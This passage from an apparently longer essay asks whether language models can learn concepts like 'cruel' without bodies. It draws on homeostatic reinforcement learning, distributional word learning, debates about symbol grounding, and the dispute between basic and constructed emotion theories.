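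The claim about safety rests on argument, since nobody had built such a language model when they wrote. Their closest evidence comes from work on simpler artificial agents, which helped one another only when the researchers coupled their internal states, so that one agent's need became a problem for the other. This gives the proposal some support, but the agents had needs whether or not they were coupled, so the coupling explains why they helped. A designer could presumably make one agent's reward depend on another's welfare without giving either a simulated body.

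### The arithmetic of hunger

Any proposal of this kind needs a rule for turning the state of a body into something an artificial agent can learn from. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and the designer usually decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supply such a rule by deriving reward from the needs of the body.

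They start with the drive, D, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state:

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the current levels of things the body regulates, such as glucose and temperature, and s₁, s₂ and so on are their set points, or ideal levels. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from those levels. The reward for any outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

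r = D(before) − D(after)

If an animal regulates only its energy, with n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is the square of the distance from the set point. The value of a meal that supplies 2 units of energy depends on how hungry the animal is.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 below set point | 4 below | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 below | 1 below | 9 | 1 | 8 |
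| 1 below | 1 above | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At set point | 2 above | 0 | 4 | −4 |

A second need reduces the value of the meal. If the starving animal in the top row is also 6 units too cold, the meal lowers its drive only from about 50.9 to 39.4, so the reward is 11.5 instead of 20. Keramati and Gutkin link this effect to findings that one need can suppress interest in satisfying another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

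They also prove that an agent that seeks this reward will look after its body, provided that it values early rewards more than late ones. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the drives after each step, the total reward works out as:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, the proof fails. An animal that starts 6 units short and eats three meals in a row gets a total reward of 20 + 12 + 4 = 36. If it first fasts until it is 8 units short, then eats four meals, the total is still −28 + 28 + 20 + 12 + 4 = 36. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total is about 34.0 for eating at once and about 24.8 for fasting first.

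This account explains well why food is good for a hungry animal, but not why cruelty is bad. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to social rewards is a key challenge. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach but still deals with eating. Under the theory, things like money can acquire value by predicting food. Explaining kindness in the same way, as something that eventually gets a person fed, would poorly describe why people jump into rivers to save strangers.

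Even for thirst, the link between reward and need is indirect. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use a drink's taste and feel to estimate how much it will help. Saccharin is appealing for the same reason, although it supplies no energy. So an animal learns what is good from a signal that usually accompanies the satisfaction of a need. Human ratings also give a language model an indirect signal, one that usually accompanies what people value, though the needs behind the ratings are the raters' and not the model's.

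### Would a simulated need be enough?

The simulated animal in the table will never starve, because the program keeps calculating even if the animal's deficit reaches 600. Man and colleagues criticise earlier artificial agents for a similar reason. Those agents were programmed to keep some number within a range, but failing to do so did not affect how they worked. The researchers want the regulated quantity to affect the system's ability to function. Kadambi's group also asks only for the right function, and UCLA Health describes the group's goal as building "functional analogues" of internal embodiment.

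Others think only a living thing can have needs. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas stressed that an organism continually rebuilds itself out of what it takes in, whereas the fuel an engine burns doesn't become part of the engine. An organism has to stay active to exist, while a machine can be switched off for a year and still exist. Damasio's position is less clear. He thinks consciousness requires a body, as Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* reports, yet he has proposed machines that would have equivalents of feelings.

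A program that simulates a storm makes nothing wet, but a program that simulates addition does add, and regulation seems closer to addition. If low energy will actually shut a robot down, and the robot acts to prevent this, then it is regulating something, whatever it is made of. A follower of Jonas can reply that shutting down isn't dying, since engineers can restart the robot or restore its software from a copy. But engineers could also build a robot that they couldn't restore. The follower would then have to say what living tissue adds, and the most likely answer is that only living tissue feels. That may be true, but a machine without feelings might still apply "cruel" correctly.

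### What bodies need and what people say

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gives AI developers a different reason to think about bodies. He argues that much of what matters to people is implicit in bodily systems that evolution built and the brain barely monitors. Cells fight early cancers, gut microbes help keep people healthy, and a pregnant woman's body makes many adjustments for the fetus. An AI system that learns values only from what people say and choose will miss most of this. It may also follow stated wishes that would harm the person's body. A girl with anorexia may say she shouldn't eat today when her heart is close to failing. A jiu-jitsu student may tell a robot sparring partner to attack as hard as it can, but the robot needs to know how much force her elbow can take.

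Miller is surely right that people's words are an incomplete guide to what is good for them. It is more doubtful that organs literally have values, and he accepts that the person's wishes should sometimes take priority, as when a dying patient refuses treatment that would prolong a painful life. His remedy is to give AI systems more knowledge of the body, by having them learn evolutionary medicine and use sensors that track it. Having bodies of their own would not help them much with this, since people had livers long before anyone found out what a liver does.

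### From where values began to who can learn them

Even if Damasio is right that valuing began with animals regulating their bodies, it doesn't follow that only such animals can learn what is good or bad. Geometry may have begun with measuring fields, but pupils learn it without measuring any. Someone who thinks values require a body could object that geometry no longer depends on fields, whereas good and bad still depend on needs, since nothing would be bad for anyone in a world without needs. That seems plausible, but the needs are those of the creature that benefits or suffers, and the judge doesn't have to share them. Horses can't vomit, so an overfull stomach is dangerous for them, and a vet knows this even though she can vomit herself. Gardeners likewise know that drought is bad for an oak.

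The defender can say that the vet understands the horse by analogy with her own hunger and pain, and she probably does in part. But the argument needs the stronger premise that nobody could understand the horse in any other way, and the origin of values in bodily regulation does not support that premise. Observation could support it, because if the premise is true, a system without a body should make mistakes when a judgment depends on how bad a bodily state is. It might misjudge how cruel it is to make a prisoner stand for ten hours, or whether it is worse to withhold water than food. Writers have described thirst and torture at length, so the mistakes might be easier to find with dull discomforts that few people write about.

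The case for needing a body is stronger for caring than for knowing. Knowing what a horse needs doesn't make anyone feed it, while a creature with needs of its own at least has a reason to act. But those needs give it a reason to look after itself, not others. Crocodiles regulate their bodies very successfully and show no sign of concern for their prey. Concern for others must come from something more, perhaps beginning with the care of offspring. Keramati and Gutkin mention parental sacrifice as a case in which animals give up the bodily stability that the theory says they seek.

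## The case that language carries enough

Many of the people who wrote a language model's training text have touched a hot stove, though the model never has. They write "stove" near "careful" and "burn", and they condemn anyone who would hold another person's hand to a hot stove. Feelings affect which words people put together across billions of sentences, so a system that predicts those sentences well has to learn much of the pattern. The third position is therefore that the model doesn't need its own body, because human bodies have already shaped the text it learns from.

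Defenders of this view can concede that the model never learns what a burn feels like, and that it may not care who gets burned. They claim only that it can learn to apply a concept such as "cruel" and use it to explain and predict.

### Learning a word from its neighbours

Distributional learning means working out what a word means from the words around it, and people do it too. Dong, Mak and colleagues (2024), in *Learning new words via reading*, gave 76 adults very short stories containing invented adjectives. In one story, the narrator has a "plarous" argument with a friend, whose plarous words hurt. Each adjective appeared in only two stories. The participants then guessed an English equivalent for each adjective, and their guesses tended to match the valence of the stories, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they were. Other tests of whether the participants had learned the words' valence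 gave mixed results.

A computer can do something similar by counting. Turney and Littman, in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, described a simple method in the early 2000s. They chose seven favourable words, such as "good" and "nice", and seven unfavourable ones, such as "bad" and "nasty". For any other word, a program counted how often it occurred within ten words of each of these fourteen. It then compared the count with what chance would produce:

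association(word, seed) = log₂ [ p(word and seed together) / (p(word) × p(seed)) ]

The association is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if twice as often, and −1 if half as often. The word's valence score is its total association with the favourable words minus its total association with the unfavourable ones.

Suppose "plarous" occurs in 200 of a million passages. The counts below are invented and use only two seed words of each kind.

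| Seed word | Passages with the seed word | Expected with "plarous" by chance | Found with "plarous" | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 50,000 | 10 | 5 | −1 |
| nice | 20,000 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| bad | 20,000 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| nasty | 5,000 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

"Nasty" occurs in one passage in 200, so by chance it would occur in one of the 200 passages with "plarous", but it occurs in eight. The score is (−1 − 1) − (2 + 3) = −7, so "plarous" is clearly a bad thing to be. The comparison with chance matters because "good" is more common than "bad". An equally rare adjective that occurred ten times with "good" and eight times with "bad" would lean slightly towards "bad", because chance alone would give ten and four.

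Turney and Littman ran their program on the web pages indexed by the search engine AltaVista, which they estimated to contain at least a hundred billion words. The program agreed with human labels for 82.8% of 3,596 words. When it could skip mild words, it agreed for more than 95% of those it labeled.

People had to tell the program which seed words were favourable. A language model gets no such list, but its training text records that people look for what they call good and complain about what they call bad, so the two groups of words are not interchangeable.

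One of the program's mistakes could be cited as evidence that a body is necessary, but it happened because the program scored each word separately and took the average. A reviewer recommended a bank only to people who would enjoy "a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in your pockets". Anyone who can feel touch would recognise this as a complaint, but the program scored it as praise, mainly because "warm" is a favourable word. A language model represents each word in the context of the others, so it can at least distinguish a warm welcome from warm hands in one's pocket.

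### Why prediction rewards a model for representing feelings

Suppose a teacher in a story tells the class that Daniel stole the lunch money, and the next sentence begins "Daniel looked at the". The next word may well be "floor" if Daniel is ashamed, but "door" is more likely if he is frightened.

Suppose the next word is "floor". With logarithms to base 2, the training penalty is 4 if the model gave that word a probability of 1/16, and 1 if it gave it 1/2. A model that represents Daniel's shame can give "floor" a higher probability, and training strengthens whatever in the network led to the better prediction, even if the word "ashamed" never appears.

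Shame also makes Daniel more likely to mumble, avoid the teacher the next morning and lie to his mother about his day. A network could learn each of these links separately, but it is more efficient to have one internal quantity for shame that many events can raise and many predictions can use. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, give this reason for expecting models to represent emotions, and they found such representations in one of Anthropic's models. They presume that models also represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues more broadly that models sometimes infer, though only partially, what a writer believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences then affect the words they produce.

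The argument is limited because prediction rewards a model for representing shame only so far as shame changes what people write. If some part of the feeling never affected anyone's words, representing it would not improve the model's predictions.

### Harnad and Pavlick on grounding

Stevan Harnad, who posed the grounding problem, thinks no amount of text will solve it. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with GPT-4, he describes two ways people ground words. They can do it directly, by learning to recognise things and deal with them. A castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms learns which kinds are edible by trying them and sometimes getting ill. People can also ground words indirectly, through descriptions. Another castaway might say the safe mushrooms have brown gills, but this helps only a listener who already knows what "brown" and "gills" refer to.

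Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. Someone who had grounded those words directly could in principle learn the rest from definitions. Harnad argues that a language model has grounded none of them, so definitions can't help it. He calls its words "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words depend on the people who compiled it.

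Harnad admits he is surprised by how well language models do without grounding, and offers some hunches about why. A single word doesn't resemble the thing it refers to, but the overall pattern of what people say and don't say might resemble the world, on a scale that only a model can detect. Neural networks that learn a difficult category also come to represent its members as more alike and non-members as more different, much as human perception does. Harnad thinks such effects keep a model's output sensible without connecting its words to anything. He doesn't think engineers could fix this by adding a camera and arms to a model that has already learned words, because he thinks grounding has to build up from the senses. After hearing Harnad lecture, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio disagreed, arguing that the models have another kind of understanding and that the same methods extend to input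 from sensors.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "understanding". Harnad holds that understanding a sentence feels like something, so a system without feelings can't do it, however well it performs. But he also says that sorting things into categories takes only an approximate description, good enough to separate the alternatives that come up, and that a model can extend its description until it is good enough. If so, people could use a model's description of cruelty to tell which cases are cruel, and the model could presumably use the same description to do this itself for written cases.

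Ellie Pavlick argues that nobody can settle the question in advance. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), she gives two reasons to doubt that learning words like "furious" and "hungry" takes more than text. One comes from the theory that a word gets its meaning mostly from its role in thought. "The first baby born on 1st July 2037" means something although no such baby exists yet. On this theory, the meaning of "cruel" would lie largely in its links to suffering, intention, blame and apology, which people often write about.

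Pavlick's other reason is that people pass on the reference of words to one another. Almost none of her readers have met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but they can think about her once Pavlick mentions her. By the same argument, a model that reads about her can refer to her too. This gives the language position less than it needs, because a model might refer to cruelty and still be hopeless at recognising it, just as the readers couldn't pick Jean Pavlick out of a crowd. The argument from a word's role is more useful here, because someone who knows what makes an act cruel, and what usually follows from it, has much of what is needed to recognise one.

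Pavlick's group also found some evidence by giving text-only models examples that matched colour words to points in a colour space. After examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 pinks and reds, the largest models named distant colours such as navy better than chance, though far from perfectly. The models' arrangement of colour words partly matched the arrangement of the colours, so a few examples helped to line the two up. A hiker who knows which way north and east are can work out south and west in the same way. Unlike Hume's man with the missing shade of blue, these models had never seen any colour. The experiment would be harder to run on shame, because shame has no equivalent of a colour space to take the examples from.

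### How much of the body people write down

All this assumes that people write about their bodies and feelings often enough. Wu, Wahle and Mohammad (2025), in *The Language of Interoception*, found no earlier count of how often people mention body parts, so they searched about 80,000 blog sentences and more than 100 million tweets for 295 body-part words. At least one of these words occurred in 10.4% of the blog sentences and 6 to 7% of the tweets.

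Those figures include sentences like "I will be back", so the researchers also searched for phrases such as "my back" and "her heart". They checked 100 of these, and 92 referred to somebody's body. Phrases with "my" occurred in roughly a sixth of the original hits, or just under 2% of all the blog sentences and just over 1% of the tweets, which is still more than a million tweets.

Sentences that mention the body also contained words associated with emotion more often in 36 of 42 comparisons. The biggest differences, around 15 percentage points, were for unpleasant words and words that suggest a lack of control. "My stomach" was most associated with sadness and "my chest" with anger. Lahnakoski et al. (2024) used similar statistics to draw body maps for different emotions and found consistent patterns for 18 emotions.

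What people write about their bodies may reflect their physical health. Wu and colleagues found that, across 25 American cities, tweets with phrases such as "my back" were more common where more residents had frequent physical distress, with a correlation of 0.72. They do not claim that one causes the other, and differences in income or education might explain both.

Naming a body part is different from describing a sensation, though. "My hair" and "my face" were common in tweets, and neither phrase reveals much about what a person feels inside. "My heart is broken" describes a feeling, but "heart" may be only a figure of speech. *A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025), a review of research on bodily maps of emotion, raises the question of whether some bodily expressions come from metaphor and language without any physiological change. A model that learns those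 expressions learns how people talk about heartbreak, which may differ from what happens in their chests.

### Where words run out

The biggest problem for the language position is that people have few words for inner sensations and use them inconsistently. A patient describes a stomach pain with words borrowed from knives and fires, such as "sharp" or "burning", and the doctor still has to press on the abdomen to find out more. Two people who both say they feel anxious may have different sensations, one a tight chest and the other a churning gut. Words for sensations are also hard to teach, because a parent can't point to a twinge the way they can point to a tile to teach a child "turquoise".

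People also tend to mention their bodies when something is wrong. The words that Wu and colleagues found most often alongside body parts included "hurt", "sore" and "sick", so people probably write less about a comfortable body. Fear and sadness are among the concepts that people connect most strongly with sensations inside the body, and both matter when someone judges whether an act is cruel. Text may therefore contain the least information about feeling where feeling matters most. More text would help with sensations that people rarely mention, but it would help less with inconsistency, since a model that read more uses of "anxious" would only get a better estimate of the mix of ways people use the word.

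The best reply is that people learned these words under the same limitation. A father can't feel his daughter's fear, so he can teach her the word only from what he sees and hears. When a dog barks and she hides behind his legs, he says "you're scared", and if she calls a dull afternoon scary, he corrects her. If part of fear never showed in what anybody said or did, nobody could have corrected her for getting it wrong, so it is hard to see how using the word with ordinary competence could require it. The people in Dong's experiment likewise learned the valence of new words from a few sentences, although they already knew from experience what hurt feelings were like.

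But this reply doesn't account for cases that nobody has taught the girl about, where her own fear may still guide her. Since her body works much like other people's, she and they might agree about a new case even if none of them had ever put the reason into words. Suppose a guard straps down a prisoner's arms and leaves a feather taped under his nose. Most people would see at once that this is cruel, probably because they can imagine the itch. A model has to judge this from what people have written about itches, feathers and being unable to move. It may well succeed in this case, since people do write about itching, but its success is again doubtful for dull discomforts that hardly anyone mentions.

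The view that language carries enough would be hard to defend if models kept misjudging such discomforts even as their training text grew, while people who had never discussed these discomforts agreed about them. Without that agreement, there would be no shared verdict for the models to miss. The mistakes would also have to cluster around bodily sensation, because mistakes spread evenly over all kinds of cases would more likely come from poor reasoning.

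Pavlick describes a more direct test, which would compare two models trained on the same text, only one of which also had some form of grounding. Her group tried this with cooking videos and found no difference, but she gives the result little weight, partly because the text covered a narrow subject and partly because they might have added the video badly. To test "cruel" this way, researchers could give one model recordings of people's heartbeat and breathing as they watched or read about the events in the text. If that model judged new cases more as people do than the text-only model did, text alone would have left something out. Even then, what was missing might be information about human bodies, which a model could get without having a body.

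## Are emotions inherited bodily programs or learned categories?

How much a learner can find out about anger from people's writing depends partly on what anger is. According to basic emotion theory, a family of views, a few emotions are inherited programs, each with its own expression, bodily changes and function. According to the theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes each emotion by using learned concepts to interpret and regulate the state of the body. A language model might be able to grasp an emotion even if it is an inherited program, and might not easily pick it up even if it is a learned category.

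### Anger as an inherited program

The best-known version of basic emotion theory comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman. He held that natural selection gave our ancestors quick responses to recurring problems, such as predators, rivals, rotten food and the loss of a companion. When a woman's car skids on ice, she grips the wheel, her eyes widen and her heart pounds before she has time to think about the danger. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) finds that theorists in this tradition agree on at least five basic emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

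On this view, two outbursts are both anger because the same program produced them. Ekman called each emotion a family whose members vary around a theme, so irritation at a slow queue and fury at a thief can both be anger. The bodily changes are part of the emotion, which would exist even without the word "anger". Culture influences what makes people angry and whether they show it, so a waiter may smile at a customer who has made him angry.

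The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp looked for the programs in brain regions below the cortex that humans share with other mammals. He described seven systems and wrote their names in capitals (SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY) to distinguish the circuits from the everyday words. In his view, a rat can be in a state of RAGE although rats have no concept of anger.

Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen have loosened the theory. They study voices and gestures as well as faces, distinguish many more emotions than Ekman first did, and accept that one emotion can shade into another, as awe does into fear, and that context affects how people read a face. According to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, recent versions of the theory still treat prototypical expressions as signals of specific emotions. An angry person who doesn't scowl therefore doesn't contradict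 the theory, but evidence that scowls have no special connection with anger would count against it.

### Anger as a learned category

A brain has to work out what caused the signals it receives from the eyes, ears and gut, and get the body ready for whatever comes next. Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks it does this by drawing on past situations that resemble the present one. Suppose a man is about to meet the manager who gave his promotion to someone else. If his brain prepares by drawing on past episodes of anger, his blood pressure rises, he gets ready to shout, and he feels angry. If it draws on past episodes of stage fright instead, he feels nervous. On her view, his concept of anger or stage fright helps to make his heart pound, rather than just labeling the pounding afterwards.

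In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida compare emotions with food to explain what makes two episodes both anger. People eat grasshoppers in some situations and kill them as pests in others, and the insect's anatomy doesn't determine which. Grasshoppers and apples both count as food because people eat them. Similarly, angry people may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, with their bodies prepared for whichever action they take. These episodes are alike because the behaviour serves a similar goal in its situation, such as removing an obstacle or punishing someone.

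The goals vary too, which raises the question of what all cases of anger have in common. Barrett and Lida reply that this question makes sense only if you already accept the rival theory. That may be a fair answer rather than an evasion, since gardeners use the word "weed" perfectly well even though there is no feature that all weeds share.

Words and culture play a much larger role in Barrett and Lida's account than in Ekman's. A girl sees her mother slam a door, her brother sulk and her grandfather go quiet, and hears adults call all three angry. Hearing the same word each time prompts her to look for something the three have in common. Barrett and Lida think cultures pass down emotion categories this way, as tools for regulating bodies.

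But the evidence that words help people learn emotion categories is mixed. Van Heijst and colleagues describe an experiment Barrett helped run, in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Hearing the categories' labels as feedback didn't help them learn. As of 2023, van Heijst and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the theory on infants.

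Barrett and her critics agree that evolution shaped valence and arousal, but they disagree about whether it also shaped anger. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (West, Mulligan and Lindquist, 2026), a recent restatement of Barrett's theory, describes affect as necessary but not sufficient for emotion. On this view, an unpleasant, stirred-up state becomes anger or fear when the brain makes sense of it with a concept.

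### Looking for anger in the heart and skin

If anger is a program with its own physiology, it should change the body in a recognisable way. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, looked for such changes in 202 laboratory studies. Those studies used films, mental imagery, harassment and other methods to make adults emotional, and measured autonomic responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. The analysis covered 8,443 people and 739 comparisons between an emotional or neutral episode and a resting baseline.

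Emotion clearly changed the measured responses. The paper's summary reports that average responses rose for 59.4% of the measures, and the detailed results show changes in 22 of the 35 combinations of condition and measure that had enough data. But the changes looked similar across emotions. The numbers below are some of the average rises above the resting level, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Disgust |
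|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.47 | Too few studies |
| Brief rises in sweating | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

You may be able to infer from sweaty palms that someone is stirred up, but not whether the cause was an insult or good news. Results also varied between studies of the same emotion. For heart rate in fear, about 83% of the variation came from real differences between results rather than chance. Siegel and colleagues also trained a pattern-recognition program on many measures at once. It identified a fairly high share of the anger cases but mistook other emotions for anger nearly as often.

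A basic emotion theorist could point to the difference between anger and disgust in the table. Anger raises heart rate, while disgust hardly affects it, and their margins of error don't overlap. Heart rate alone can't be a fingerprint of anger, though, since fear raises it about as much.

Siegel and colleagues hold the constructed view, and Barrett is one of the two senior authors. Defenders of basic emotions reply that "anger" is too broad a category to test. Van Heijst and colleagues report that distinctive patterns appear for subtypes, such as anger that makes people withdraw and anger in self-defence. A 2010 review of 134 studies by Sylvia Kreibig similarly proposed that disgust at contamination differs from disgust at mutilation. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig reported the most common response to each emotion without giving larger studies more weight. They also reasonably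 ask whether these subtypes are still versions of one emotion. If basic emotion theorists keep adding subtypes until every situation has its own bodily pattern, their view will be close to Barrett's.

In another reply, Robert Levenson argues that laboratory methods may be too weak to produce the real patterns. This is plausible, since ethics committees would not let experimenters cause intense fear. But if he is right, the theory is hard to test in a laboratory.

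The constructed view has the same problem. Siegel and colleagues say it is compatible with finding no distinctive pattern for an emotion, and with finding one if individual episodes vary a lot around it. Two earlier experiments that used the same films and music each found patterns that distinguished emotions, but the two sets didn't match. Barrett and Lida compare such patterns to the average American household, which had 2.53 people in 2020, although no actual household did. They are right that an average can mislead. But few studies in the meta-analysis varied the situation systematically. Siegel and colleagues could therefore show that responses vary, but not that they vary to suit the situation, which is what the theory predicts.

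### Faces around the world

Ekman's most famous evidence concerns faces. In 1971, he and Wallace Friesen published a study of Fore people in New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders. They told each person a short story, such as one about someone whose child had died, and asked which of two or three photographed faces fitted it. People usually chose the face Ekman and Friesen expected, although adults didn't reliably distinguish fear from surprise.

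In *What's Real?*, Barrett and Theriault (2025) describe a meta-analysis of about 100 later studies of this kind, in which 22,000 people from 20 countries labelled posed scowls as anger more often than chance. They question what this shows, because most of the studies used the same method and the people in the photographs were posing. People might agree that a scowl means anger without usually scowling when angry, just as almost everyone recognises the shape on a Valentine's card as a heart even though real hearts don't look like that. The agreement also weakens when people sort photographs into piles however they like. Van Heijst and colleagues report that Americans' piles matched the standard categories better than those of people in remote traditional societies.

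For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. The networks identified 16 kinds of facial expression and the contexts in which they appeared, such as weddings and sporting competitions. The researchers found that 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts held across 12 regions of the world. This is much better evidence than another study of posed photographs would be, because the people in the videos weren't posing for psychologists, although some were no doubt posing for the camera.

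The result still doesn't show that each expression reveals one inherited emotion. The people who labelled faces to train the network were English speakers in India, so the study couldn't show that people elsewhere would sort the same faces the same way. Nor did anyone ask the people in the videos what they felt. Barrett could accept the result, since weddings have much in common everywhere and people may learn similar ways of behaving at them. However, a theory that makes variation the norm wouldn't lead us to expect as much as 70%.

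Culture has less influence on evidence from infants and animals. Van Heijst and colleagues describe a study in which human infants and 11 other primate species made largely similar faces when they tasted sweet and bitter liquids. Monkeys aren't taught to grimace at bitter tastes, but liking and disliking a taste differ in valence, which both sides agree is inherited.

### Emotion words across languages

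If all humans inherit the same few emotions, one might expect languages to divide up feelings in much the same way. Joshua Jackson and colleagues tested this in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019). They looked for single words that name two concepts. Persian, for instance, uses "ænduh" for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses one word for grief and anxiety. Speakers presumably find feelings that share a word similar. The researchers collected such overlaps for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages and mapped the connections for each of 20 language families.

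The maps varied a great deal between language families. Surprise was close to fear in the Austronesian languages, which include Hawaiian and Malay, but close to hope and wanting in the Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai. Families that were geographically close tended to have more similar maps. In all the families, though, valence and arousal helped predict which concepts would share a word.

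This pattern fits Barrett's view better than Ekman's, because the common structure lies in affect and the finer divisions differ. Kristen Lindquist, one of the researchers, works on the constructed view. A basic emotion theorist can answer that vocabulary is a poor guide to what people feel. Many languages use one word for blue and green, but their speakers can still see the difference. So the study is better evidence about emotion concepts than about emotional states. That still matters for a language model, because it has to learn the concepts, and a model trained mostly on English could learn English divisions as if they were universal.

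### Switching emotions on in animals

The most direct evidence for inherited programs comes from studies of animals' brains. Van Heijst and colleagues summarise Panksepp's findings. Stimulating the SEEKING circuit makes an animal search and explore. Stimulating certain areas below the cortex makes young animals cry as though they had lost their mothers, and brain scans of sad humans show activity along similar pathways. Panksepp and his colleagues also found that rats still wrestle playfully after surgeons remove their cortex soon after birth. Culture seems unlikely to explain any of these findings.

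Barrett and Lida reply that animals have no single response to threat. Rats avoid a dangerous place if they can, freeze if they are confined, and kick bedding at the threat or bite it if they can't escape. They also use different brain circuits to defend themselves against a cat than against a rival rat. In a 2008 experiment, Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge injected a drug at particular points in rats' brains. At some of these points, the drug made rats eat in a quiet, familiar place but kick defensively in a bright, noisy one. So even direct interference with the brain had effects that depended on the surroundings.

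These findings count against one inherited program per emotion word, but not against inherited programs in general. A rat that inherits one way of fighting cats and another way of fighting rats has more programs than Panksepp thought. His evidence for inherited ways of defending, searching and calling for help is still good, but it is much less clear whether "fear" and "anger" are accurate names for them.

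### Two theories or two subjects?

Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger think basic emotion theory and Barrett's theory may explain different things. They define an emotion as a bodily response that promotes survival and is triggered by an external event, and a feeling as the mind's representation of the bodily changes involved. On these definitions, basic emotion theory explains how emotions evolved and Barrett's theory explains what causes feelings, so the two would be compatible.

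Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected the offer in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, replying that splitting emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory. They argued that the two theories cannot be reconciled because the theories rest on incompatible assumptions and require different methods of evaluation.

In their reply, *Beyond Right and Wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) kept their definitions but proposed studying the parts of emotions, such as hand gestures and pupil size, across contexts and species instead of arguing about which camp was correct. For example, drawing back the lips seems to appease aggressors in several primate species, including humans, though people also smile when they are happy, embarrassed or merely polite.

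That is a sensible research plan, but Barrett's side has the stronger argument about her theory. She claims that concepts help to produce the racing heart as well as the feeling, and van Heijst and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2023 that her theory covers bodily states. If one inherited program produces the scowl, the racing heart and the urge to shout, she is wrong about all three, so redefining "emotion" and "feeling" doesn't remove the conflict.

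### What each theory means for a learner without a body

If Ekman is right, the word "fear" works rather like "malaria". It refers to a condition that exists whatever people call it, and people can describe its typical causes, signs and effects. A doctor who has never had malaria can diagnose it and predict its course. Similarly, a language model without the fear program could learn what frightens people, how they look when afraid and what they are likely to do next.

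A model without the inherited fear program could still be worse than people at judging new kinds of threat, because people can go by their own fear. Writers may never have explained what frightening things have in common, since their readers had the same program. But if the program responds to similar things in everyone, it should produce regular patterns in text, and the model might learn from those what triggers it.

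Barrett's theory seems to make emotion concepts easier to learn from language. If goals and situations unite the episodes people call anger, much of what a learner needs is public and constantly discussed. The girl who learned "angry" from a slammed door, a sulk and a silence had three examples, while a model has read millions. But on Barrett's account, the girl's brain also uses the concept to regulate her body, and builds it partly from her own past bodily states. A model has no body to regulate and has only other people's descriptions of their bodily states. If West and colleagues are right that emotion requires affect, a model without affect couldn't construct an emotion even if it knew every emotion concept.

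The model might still be able to apply the concepts. That depends on whether regulating one's own body is essential to having an emotion concept or just one of its uses. Barrett and Lida treat categorising a situation and preparing the body for it as parts of one process, so they could say that a model has only an imitation of the concept. But people also use emotion concepts to understand and influence each other, and van Heijst and colleagues list these uses among the functions Barrett gives emotion concepts. A model that gets a panicking caller to breathe slowly is using something like the concept of fear to regulate the caller's body.

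Unlike Ekman's view, Barrett's also creates a problem for a model that learns from text. Illustrators draw angry people scowling. If real anger varies as much as Barrett thinks, a model could learn this stereotype and fail to recognize anger in a grandfather who goes quiet. Barrett and Theriault raise a similar concern about companies that sell scowl-detecting software as a way to detect anger. But novelists often describe quiet anger and explain it, so a model trained on novels has more evidence to learn from than software that analyzes only faces.

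Neither theory can settle whether a model could learn "cruel", which isn't the name of an emotion. Someone who thinks the concept requires feeling could follow Panksepp and say that horror at cruelty depends on inherited circuits for care and distress, or follow Barrett and say that constructing horror takes a body. Someone who thinks language is enough could say with Ekman that people's reactions to cruelty are regular enough to describe, or with Barrett that cultures teach the relevant categories largely in words. The two would still disagree about whether information about a feeling can substitute for having it.

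The theories suggest different places to look for a model's mistakes. If a few emotions are inherited programs, a model should have more trouble with judgements that depend on fear or disgust than with those that depend on culturally specific feelings that people have to teach each other, such as wounded honour. Barrett's theory suggests instead that mistakes should be most common where people seldom put their goals and bodily states into words, whichever emotion is involved.

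In both theories, bodily change is also a normal part of emotion, but neither establishes how much emotion a person would still feel if the brain stopped receiving signals about those changes. Spinal injuries block some of these signals, so studying people who have them can help answer this question.

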